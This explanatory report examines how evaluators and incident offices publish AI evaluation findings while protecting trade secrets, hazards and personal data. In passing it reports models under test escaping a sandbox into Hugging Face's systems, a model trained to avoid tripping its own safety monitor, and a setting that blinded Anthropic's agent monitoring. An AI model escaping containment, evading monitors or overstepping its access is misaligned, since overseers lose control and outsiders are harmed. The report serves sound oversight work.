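# Protecting confidentiality when intermediaries publish AI evaluation and incident data

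## Who publishes AI evaluation data and what they are trusted with

AI developers, the companies that build models such as GPT and Claude, hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how they fail. Some of it reaches the public through intermediaries, which receive non-public information from developers and publish findings from it. Independent evaluators, government institutes and incident-reporting offices all act as intermediaries, under quite different rules.

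Intermediaries publish this data because full disclosure and self-assessment by developers both work badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that developers cannot publish everything because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It also argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. Other industries use auditors, who read private material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. Developers who open their records usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

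### What evaluations and incident reports contain

An evaluation is a structured test or review of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, or of its developer's practices. Its most familiar product is a score. In April 2026 SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risk, had about a week to test two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical laboratory work, and outscored every human specialist who had taken it. SecureBio also counted refusals, and three of its biologists talked with the models in open-ended conversations for about 22 hours.

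Scores are based on transcripts, the full record of what testers asked and what the model answered, which are much harder to publish. In one exchange that SecureBio quoted, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a protein-design tool for a purpose with possible harmful uses, then named suitable tools anyway. A simple count of refusals would have missed this, but printing the whole passage would have revealed the answer to readers and to any future model trained on the page. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the tools with bracketed descriptions. Removing specific information from a document before its release is called redaction.

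Some evaluations examine the developer's own operations. In March 2026, a staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the traffic was much less likely to be monitored. Such work produces a description of a safeguard and a way around it. Evaluators may also receive internal records. When METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

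California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which are serious events involving advanced models. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute lists four items for the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

An evaluator can run the same test on several developers' models and publish the method separately from the results. An incident happens once, the developer involved often writes the account, and the basic facts alone may reveal whose model it was. Sometimes one event leads to both evaluation and incident reports. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent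 six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done, as Charnock and colleagues describe.

### Kinds of intermediary

METR and SecureBio are independent evaluators, and developers give them access voluntarily. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a great deal of free model access. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses in its public reports whether it took funding. Developers trust both organisations with things the public never gets. For example, SecureBio tested a variant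 of GPT-5.6 Sol with no trained refusals.

Government institutes run similar tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates models from major companies before and after release, and it can draw on national-security information that no nonprofit has. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, lists what its testers need: a version of the model that complies with any request, a way to switch safeguards off, and the developer's own test results for comparison.

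Nine countries and the European Union also pool their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the network's July 2026 guidance, recommends keeping test questions or answers private, because a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones. A test whose questions are kept secret for this reason is called a held-out test. Intermediaries therefore have their own secrets to keep, including some from developers. SecureBio, for example, reports performance only as summary statistics so that a developer cannot pick out particular tasks and train for them.

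Unlike the other publishers, California's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the law requires developers to provide. They must report an incident within 15 days, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and from 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with the incidents anonymised and combined.

Industry bodies and incident exchanges again rely on information that organisations provide voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, published an account of how its members use outside assessors. It attributes practices to "various" members, so readers cannot tell which company does what. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, operates an exchange where organisations submit accounts of attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them. The exchange circulates anonymised versions.

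What an intermediary can learn depends heavily on its legal basis. A developer cannot refuse the California office, but the office's form requires little more than a paragraph. METR gets raw model reasoning and interviews with staff, but any developer can decline to take part next time. Legislators have started to close this gap. Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

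### From access to publication

Information passes through roughly seven stages between a developer's files and a published page, and it can leak or be lost at any of them.

1. The two sides agree terms, covering what the intermediary may see and what it may publish. Anything the contract excludes is lost before testing begins.
2. The developer opens access to a model, to documents or to staff. How much to open is a matter of dispute. The Frontier Model Forum favours the minimum necessary information, while Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant every request unless they can give a specific reason for refusing. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved.
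3. The intermediary runs its tests and so creates new confidential material. Leaks here tend to be mundane. METR (2026) warns its staff about calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays, and about telling outsiders that METR does *not* have access to some model, since that narrows down what it does have. In May 2026 an outside researcher found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive model output that METR had put in the database by mistake. METR (2026) believes that attackers who were probing its systems at the time never found it.
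4. The intermediary analyses the material and drafts. It may use aggregation, which means publishing one figure computed from several developers' data in place of each developer's own. It may use de-identification, which means removing or coarsening details so that a record no longer points to its source. Both discard information on purpose.
5. The developer reads the draft, corrects errors and marks what it considers confidential. SecureBio allows this but gives developers no authority to remove results because they look bad. Some agreements let a developer pull out altogether at this stage.
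6. The intermediary settles the redactions, including any that it wants itself because a passage would help someone cause harm.
7. The intermediary publishes. The result can be anything from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed report. Readers may then attempt re-identification: working out the source of a de-identified record, or the value behind an aggregate, usually by combining it with other information.

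The process is shorter at an incident-reporting office. The office doesn't negotiate with the developer because a statute sets the terms, and it relies on the developer's own account rather than testing, so it may never see the underlying logs.

### Too much disclosure and too little

A careless disclosure can hurt a developer by revealing to rivals how it trains its models, or to attackers what its monitoring misses. Courts can also force the disclosure of an evaluator's work. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal order that made Capital One, a US bank, produce a security consultant's report on a breach of the bank's systems.

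Disclosure can also harm the public. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* disclosed that the variant without refusals had reliably found a way past a commercial system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio said the method was already known and awkward to carry out in practice, and did not describe it in the summary. If the method had been new and easy, even revealing that it existed might have been too dangerous.

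Either kind of harm could end the supply of information. Charnock and colleagues expect a chilling effect for as long as assessments are voluntary, because a developer that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive competitors avoid. This argument is about incentives, and the security incidents METR disclosed in 2026 don't test it, since METR believes no sensitive information got out. But the worry does affect how evaluators behave. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies was one reason it let participants leave silently and contested relatively few redactions.

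A publication can also leave out so much that nobody can check it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency as the default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. But Brundage and colleagues complain that public accounts rarely give the exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

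Redaction is only one reason readers can't verify much of a report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see, such as Anthropic's internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration in its research. A member of the public could read every sentence but verify few of them. METR tried to flag where non-public evidence had shaped its own conclusions, which at least tells readers where they are taking its word.

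An intermediary is under more pressure to avoid leaks than to avoid uninformative reports. A leak has an identifiable victim, who will complain and may stop cooperating, while an uninformative report mostly harms people who will never learn what they missed. An intermediary that only responds to complaints will therefore probably publish too little. There is also no agreed standard to prevent this. After a meeting of the international network, UK AISI recorded that the question of what evaluators should share was still open.

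### Anonymity among a handful of developers

Leaving out names works tolerably well when hospitals and tax offices publish statistics about individuals, because each person is one among thousands. It protects AI developers less because there are so few of them. METR's assessment of early 2026, for example, covered four. A reader who knew nothing else would have a one-in-four chance of attributing an anonymous finding correctly, and the people who read such reports usually know much more. The other developers can infer the most, since each can subtract its own figure from an average.

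The field is so small that even a general remark can reveal confidential information. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not casually say that no lab is close to managing a particular task, because that reveals something about each lab. Precise numbers are riskier still. If an intermediary reported that an unnamed model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, anyone with SecureBio's published results could quickly identify the model.

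A single detail can identify the developer involved in an incident. Charnock and colleagues list cases from the summer of 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which a model under test got into another company's systems. That description fits all three developers. If a report adds that the model escaped by exploiting a vulnerability in its sandbox, rather than through a misconfigured test environment, the description fits only OpenAI. The cause of the escape is also the detail that an engineer at another developer would most need to prevent a repeat.

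## Deciding which information needs protection

A single fact, such as the cause of a sandbox escape, can be both sensitive and instructive. An intermediary that withholds its whole file keeps other engineers from learning from it, but publishing everything exposes the developer. The intermediary can avoid most of both problems by reviewing each fact separately. For each one, it needs to know whom the release would harm, how long the danger would last and what it could still publish.

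It is best to decide which information needs protection before the results are in, because afterwards a developer may sincerely come to regard an embarrassing result as a commercial secret. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins, covering the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. They would have to justify any later change. Such a plan could also list the classes of information to be protected. Testing will still turn up things that nobody listed, but the list makes it harder to invent a class to fit a bad result.

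Intermediaries need to decide how to protect each piece of information separately, rather than each document as a whole, because one transcript can contain a customer's name, a secret test question and a hazardous laboratory step, and each needs different treatment.

### Classes of sensitive information

Trade secrets and training methods cause the most argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material the company can't share publicly. Releasing such information mainly harms the developer, because competitors could copy work it paid for. These secrets probably lose their value quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading labs at about two months, so a lab may release six models within a year of developing a training method. Some ideas stay useful for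 longer, so it is safer to set a date for reviewing the protection than a date when it automatically ends.

A training method may be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings between labs and evaluators said this often leads to arguments and redactions, because what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Suppose that a developer trained a model against its own safety monitor, so that the model learned not to set the monitor off. The intermediary can leave out the algorithm, the data and the amount of compute, but it should still say that the training made the monitor less reliable. Otherwise, readers will put too much trust in the monitor's reassuring results. The intermediary should also ask the developer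 what a competitor could do with each detail it wants withheld. Nearly everything in a company's files has some commercial value, so a bare claim of commercial sensitivity could be used to withhold almost anything.

An unfixed security weakness endangers the developer, its customers and anyone an attacker could reach through the model. Most of the danger ends when the developer fixes the flaw and somebody confirms that the fix works. It lasts longer for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. It may also last longer for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because a prompt that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model.

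In the meantime, the intermediary can usually describe the kind of weakness, how often the attack succeeded and how long the fix took. A reader can understand that one setting blinded part of Anthropic's monitoring without learning which setting. But descriptions can reveal more than intended. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to work out what readers could infer from information before sharing it, and to make sure that even general descriptions of a jailbreak test don't point to the prompts.

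Details that would help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon endanger people with no connection to the evaluation. Neither the developer nor the intermediary can accept that risk on their behalf, so the developer's permission is not enough to justify publishing such details. How long the danger lasts depends on the weapon. An exploit for a software flaw loses most of its value once users install the patch, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could work just as well in twenty years, so the intermediary should treat such methods as permanently sensitive.

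An intermediary that withholds test questions can still publish the model's score and a comparison with human experts. For test sets with hazardous contents, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends explaining how the questions were created and validated, and possibly adding synthetic examples. Sometimes even a general description is dangerous because a malicious reader can learn from it which approach is worth trying, which specialists call an attention hazard. An intermediary should ask a subject expert to check for this, since a layperson can recognise explicit instructions more easily than a hint.

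Held-out test questions need protection because a leak can make the test's results unreliable, which harms the intermediary and everyone who relies on those results. The questions should stay confidential for as long as anyone uses the test. After that, the intermediary can release them, except any that are hazardous in themselves.

Holding back a few questions probably isn't enough. The Canadian AI Safety Institute says developers can use the published part of a test to generate similar training material, so evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially. How large is still debated. The institute also suggests comparing a model's scores on the secret and public questions. A much higher public score is a sign that the model has seen the public questions.

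Readers can learn a good deal from a score without seeing the questions if they also know how uncertain the score is. In the institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A rival model that scored 87% might therefore be no better. Publishing the interval reveals nothing about the questions and prevents the common mistake of treating such a gap as proof that one model is better.

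Personal data enters an evaluation through users' conversations, customer records and interviews with staff. Releasing it harms the people concerned, who usually had no say in the evaluation. The data stays sensitive after the developer retires the model, because a medical detail remains private for at least as long as the person lives. Readers can generally learn as much from counts and paraphrases as from the original data. Removing a name may not be enough to hide someone's identity. If a monitoring team has two members, their colleagues can narrow "an engineer on the monitoring team" to those two people.

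Legally privileged material consists mainly of confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Its release could damage the developer in court, and in some cases even showing it to an evaluator could weaken the legal protection. It stays sensitive indefinitely, although the developer can waive the privilege. An intermediary should normally refuse such material. It will rarely be needed, because American law protects what a client and a lawyer said to each other but not the underlying facts. An evaluator can reconstruct an incident from logs and interviews and tell readers that it did not see the legal advice.

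A developer may also hold material that belongs to third parties, such as a contractor's data, a cloud provider's security settings or a customer's internal documents, and it can't always give permission to publish that material. In those cases, the intermediary has to ask the owner or describe the material in general terms. How long the restriction lasts depends on the contract under which the developer received the material.

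Finally, the existence of an unreleased model, or the fact that someone is testing it, can be commercially sensitive. Competitors could change their own release plans, and customers could put off a purchase. This sensitivity normally ends on launch day, when the evaluator can say what it tested and for how long. Because a developer may only ever use a model internally, the parties need to agree on a date after which the intermediary may publish even if the model hasn't launched. Vague wording can help protect the information until then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to "July 15th models", which dates the models without naming them.

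### Grounds for redaction and their limit

None of these classes covers a finding that is merely embarrassing, and Anthropic's chief executive also excluded such findings in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Assessing training processes gives them a reason to look at the training information that developers most want to protect.

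Amodei's ground for redaction was broad. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, according to *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an article from the Argentine news site Infobae.

That limit concerns the developer's reason for a redaction, which outsiders can't observe directly. An intermediary can get some evidence by asking whether the developer would have wanted the same removal if the result had been good. If a company allows the number of test runs to be published beside a strong safety score but calls it confidential beside a weak one, the number can't be the real problem. This check fails when the secret is genuine and the finding is also bad, as in the example of training against a monitor. The intermediary then has to remove the technical detail and keep the conclusion. The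 two parties should settle in their agreement who decides if the developer objects.

By October, Anthropic had made its grounds for redaction more specific. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it could not veto publication by METR but could require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. News reports named the same three kinds of material but disagreed about how Anthropic restricts them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the Infobae article say that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives them as examples of what Anthropic may redact.

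An evaluator can judge whether removing a detail weakens the report only if it has seen the detail. Otherwise, it can only say that it lacked access to something. Readers usually lose little if the evaluator never sees customer data or legal advice. But a model's architecture may affect how far anyone can monitor its reasoning, and an evaluator needs to know about that even if the public doesn't.

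Narrow categories also don't apply to everything that METR publishes about Anthropic. For METR's November review of the August risk report, Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information. The parties may have agreed those terms before the October announcement, but a right that broad doesn't separate information that needs protection from information that doesn't. Almost everything useful that an evaluator learns from inside a company is non-public, so the report stays informative only if the developer chooses not to use the right in full.

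### What to publish by default

No list of information classes will be complete, so the default for unlisted details matters. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's default is maximum transparency, which means an evaluator publishes an unlisted detail unless it has a reason to withhold it. If the developer instead has a right to redact anything non-public, it can remove that detail without giving a reason. Many of these details are mundane, such as the wording of an instruction to the model or the number of attempts the model had at each task, but another evaluator would need them to repeat the test.

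In addition to its default, the institute says evaluators should always state at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. If a confidentiality agreement prevents even this much disclosure, readers have little basis for interpreting the score.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute names three exceptions to publication: datasets with safety-critical contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test sets that could leak into training data. None of these appears on Anthropic's October list. The institute was writing for evaluators, who worry about their own tests, while Anthropic was considering its own files. An intermediary that holds both kinds of material needs both lists, and it would be unwise to treat the institute's omission of trade secrets as permission to publish them.

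A reasonable objection to openness by default is that harmless details can combine into a harmful one, and an evaluator sorting them one at a time may not notice. For example, a testing date, a score and a remark about the model's size could together identify an unreleased system. The institute's advice about inference partly addresses this problem, if the evaluator applies it to the finished draft as well as to each fact. Withholding details by default avoids the problem but removes far too much, because it also excludes all the details that would stay harmless when combined.

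STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, shows how much an evaluator can disclose about a dangerous subject. Almost none of the information on its checklist reveals how to make anything dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard, published as *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it mainly for developers' own reports, which they found often omitted basic facts about method. The checklist covers the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and measures of uncertainty. It also includes a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why there is none, and the results that would have changed the report's conclusions.

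One STREAM entry does conflict with confidentiality, because it asks for an example question with the model's response, which could expose a held-out question or a hazardous answer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party, called an attestation. Developers may use an attestation whenever they reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest, even for details that the standard doesn't flag.

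Although the developer decides what is reasonable, it has to show the detail to someone outside the company before it can use the exception, which makes the exception a poor way of hiding something. The value of the arrangement depends on what the third party does. Readers would learn much more from a statement that an institute's biologists read all the questions and thought the test a fair measure of dangerous knowledge than from a statement that the institute received them. An intermediary writing its own report could use a second institution in the same way, particularly when it wrote the test itself.

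McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer could meet every requirement while describing a weak test, though readers would have a better chance of noticing the weakness.

### Different versions for different readers

An attestation depends on giving one reader more information than another. Tiered release extends this approach to everyone who can use the findings. The Canadian AI Safety Institute distinguishes three audiences: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks; and the developers or owners of the tested system, who may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

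Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for sharing reports from independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. The assessed company and the body supervising the evaluators would receive the full report, including confidential information. A regulator or court would also receive it in full if the findings call for corrective action. Anyone settling a particular dispute would see only the parts relevant to that dispute.

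Under the scheme, businesses that use a developer's model would receive findings about their own system. In the paper's example, a company selling a tutoring program built on a frontier model could learn how the model performs with pupils without receiving the developer's trade secrets, and the developer would not receive the tutoring company's confidential information. Insurers would get the same kind of findings about the systems they cover.

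Legislators and standards bodies would receive anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. These would show patterns to legislators drafting general rules, while a regulator that has to order a repair would see the evidence itself. The combined findings would also be used in public reporting, although with so few developers, they can reveal individual results. For each evaluation, the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

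Kalkar and colleagues have no separate version for competing developers, who would presumably see what the public sees. That is right for trade secrets, but it works badly for weaknesses that several companies share. If a jailbreak might work on other models, their developers need to know before attackers do. The intermediary could privately warn them, describing the technique and a defence without naming the model in which it found the problem. That model's developer would need to agree to this in advance, and the recipients might still guess which model it was.

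A tiered scheme can also make the public version too thin. Once a regulator has the full report, an intermediary may assume that someone responsible is handling the matter and give everyone else only a paragraph. The Canadian institute's minimum helps prevent this. Intermediaries should use tiers to decide where the withheld details go, not as a reason to withhold more. It would also help to follow Kalkar and colleagues' suggestion that an evaluator should say what it could not assess for lack of information, and should be free to report that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise a developer could secure a pass by refusing to share damaging information.

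Their scheme is a proposal, and most of the supervisory bodies it relies on either don't exist yet or don't yet have that role. They acknowledge that there is no tested consensus on how much protection proprietary information needs. Too little would deter companies from granting access, and too much would let them suppress findings.

### Sorting one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model in January 2027 and the developer plans to launch it on 1 March. The parties agree that the evaluator may publish without a launch if the model is still in internal use on 1 September. The table sorts eight invented items from the evaluation.

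| Item | Class | Who receives the detail | Release date | Publishable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and codename | Unreleased model | Named staff at the evaluator | Launch on 1 March, or 1 September at the latest | The public name and the dates of testing; without a launch, "a model in internal use" |
| 200 secret biology questions, of which the model answered 120 correctly | Held-out test; some weapons detail | The evaluator and a government institute that checks the test | Score at launch; harmless questions when the test retires; hazardous ones never | "60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%", an account of how experts wrote the questions, and a synthetic example |
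| A series of prompts that got past the biological filter in 14 of 50 attempts | Unfixed security weakness | The developer on the day of discovery; a government institute; other developers get a description of the technique | Success rate at launch, if the fix works; prompts only when they no longer work on other models | "A long conversation got past the filter in 14 of 50 attempts. We have confirmed the fix." |
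| A transcript passage with a usable step towards making a toxin | Weapons detail | The developer's biosecurity staff and a government institute | Never | A bracketed description and a biologist's opinion of how much the passage would help a novice |
| A document showing that the developer trained the model against its own safety monitor | Trade secret | The evaluator, and a regulator if it has to act | Conclusion at launch; review of the method after 12 months | "Training made the monitor less reliable, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence of safety." |
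| A customer's conversation that includes a patient's diagnosis | Personal data; third-party material | Nobody outside the evaluation team | Never | "The model gave unsafe medical advice in 3 of the 400 conversations we sampled." |
| A lawyer's memo on whether the developer must report an incident | Legally privileged | Nobody; the evaluator declines to receive it | Never, unless the developer waives privilege | The facts of the incident from logs, and a note that the evaluator did not see the legal advice |
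| Staff used the model for nine days before finishing the required safety tests | None | Everyone | Launch on 1 March, or 1 September at the latest | In full |

Keeping the model's existence confidential delays publication of everything else. Before launch, the evaluator can't report even the premature internal use, which falls into no protected class, because that would reveal the model exists. Without the September date, a developer could keep the model for its own staff and postpone the whole report indefinitely.

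If the developer hasn't fixed the filter by launch, publishing the technique's success rate would show attackers that the filter is worth attacking, but publishing nothing would leave customers trusting a safeguard that the evaluator knows is weak. The evaluator could say that the filter did not meet its standard and withhold the technique and its success rate until a fixed date. That would give attackers little they wouldn't have tried anyway, and give the developer a reason to fix the filter quickly.

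The developer would probably object most to the sentence about the monitor, and might argue that the existence of this training is itself a secret. But a competitor could do very little with such a general statement. If the evaluator left the sentence out, readers would take the absence of alarms as good news.

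## Agreeing publication rights before access begins

The contract largely determines whether the public reads a sentence like the one about the weakened monitor. The two sides can bargain more fairly before testing, when neither knows what the report will contain. After testing, the developer knows which findings it dislikes, and the evaluator could lose weeks of work if talks break down.

In December 2026, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research argued publicly over terms they had left vague. Apollo had arranged to place six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI took the scope to cover only part of one model's training. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen,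 replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer, that negotiations were still open and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke a promise or Apollo had hoped for something OpenAI never promised.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as apparently much more restrictive. "Employee level" is too vague to settle a dispute over access, because employees' access varies enormously. A list of the systems, records and staff available to evaluators, along with a log of later requests and the developer's answers, would work better. The evaluator should be free to publish an outline of the list and the log.

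### Approving, redacting, delaying and blocking

A developer can hold four powers over a report. A right of approval prevents publication until the developer agrees. A right of redaction lets the developer remove specific information but not stop the rest from being published. A right of delay lets it postpone publication, usually so that it can fix a weakness first. An exit clause lets it withdraw from the evaluation or block publication of the findings altogether.

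If the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, a developer that never replies blocks publication, even if only because its lawyer hasn't read the draft. The evaluator can avoid this if the developer has only a right to redact by a deadline, because it can publish once the deadline passes. Many arguments could be avoided if the agreement stated what happens when the developer doesn't reply.

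Published terms are vague about how long a review may take. Charnock and colleagues want reviews to be time-limited but don't suggest a number of days, and OpenAI's published contract wording requires written approval without setting a deadline. Ten working days should be enough to check facts and mark secrets in a report of ordinary length. A very long report might need twenty.

Repairs need a separate time limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is a fair request when attackers could use the flaw, but repair times vary widely. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic fixed one bug in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, whereas retraining a model might take months. Without an end date, a developer could use the right to delay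 publication to block it altogether. The contract could therefore allow up to 90 days, a common limit in software security, and delay only the passages that would help an attacker.

### Four levels of public disclosure

The parties should also decide in advance how much the evaluator will publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication and assume the developer privately receives the full findings at every level.

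At the lowest level, the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. The developer runs little risk of exposing a secret or embarrassing itself, so it may admit evaluators it would otherwise turn away, and it can still fix what they find. But nobody outside the company can press it to do so, which makes the work closer to private consulting than to oversight.

At the second level, the evaluator publishes a statement that names the developer and gives the purpose and dates of the review. This reveals almost nothing sensitive and keeps reviews from being entirely secret. Readers may wrongly assume that a developer passed the review because it took part. The evaluator could reduce that risk by adding that it is not publishing its findings and that the review is not an endorsement.

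A summary report adds the main findings, the evaluators' access, the uncertainties and the recommendations. It may take less work to write and clear for publication than a longer report, and a common rating scale would let readers compare developers whose reviews were similar enough. However, readers can't examine the evidence, and the two sides may disagree about what to include. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which a developer might want to leave out because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness.

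A detailed report also explains the methods, evidence and reasoning, so readers can separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and engineers at other companies can learn how the evaluators found a weakness. But it takes more work to write and clear for publication, and it could leak more confidential information, which may discourage developers from volunteering.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter, with a published response from the developer saying which recommendations it will adopt. That seems the right default for a continuing arrangement. A regular schedule also makes delays less harmful, because a finding held back in March while the developer repairs a flaw can appear in June without a new negotiation. For a first engagement with a nervous developer, a summary may be a reasonable concession, provided that the contract lists the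 headings it must cover. If the parties wait for the results before choosing between a detailed report and a summary, a developer with bad results will always have a reason to prefer the summary.

### Terms that developers have accepted

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts with outside evaluators. Under one excerpt, if a model isn't public on the evaluator's proposed publication date, its outputs and the evaluator's own results from it are OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written permission to publish them. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality from results in non-commercial research if they come from the version that OpenAI has made generally available.

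The distinction makes sense, since anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but the exemption applies only to the released version. Evaluators often test an earlier snapshot or a variant without refusals, and those may never go on sale. Even after a launch, results from those versions stay confidential until the two-year term ends, or longer if they are trade secrets. At the pace of releases that Kalkar and colleagues describe, a lab could launch a dozen newer models in two years. Under the excerpts, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to.

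METR's tests of unreleased models used to depend on non-disclosure agreements like these. OpenAI lists METR's GPT-5 report among the publications it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy. METR (2026) opened its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

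An informal understanding can work well for years, and METR's experience suggests that this one did. But it gives little protection when it matters most, when a finding is bad enough to threaten a launch and the people who reached the understanding no longer make the decision. OpenAI was evidently able to accept firmer terms. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI and three other developers had supplied non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report without requiring METR to get their approval before publishing.

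METR and Redwood Research then carried out two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, on different terms. One was their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the evaluators describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The evaluators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out.

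OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and in response the evaluators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Comments from people who know the system can improve a report, and accepting them is compatible with editorial control, which is the intermediary's right to decide what its report concludes and says, subject only to agreed redactions. However, readers can't tell whether a change was an improvement or a concession to the developer, so the evaluator should keep a record of the comments it accepts and be free to publish a description of them.

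The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of a two-month episode. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's internal inquiry and planned repairs. The evaluators' right to describe the scope was valuable because it let readers of their report see how much was excluded.

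The other summer review tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. The two evaluators could therefore tell the public more about one of their OpenAI reviews that summer than about the other.

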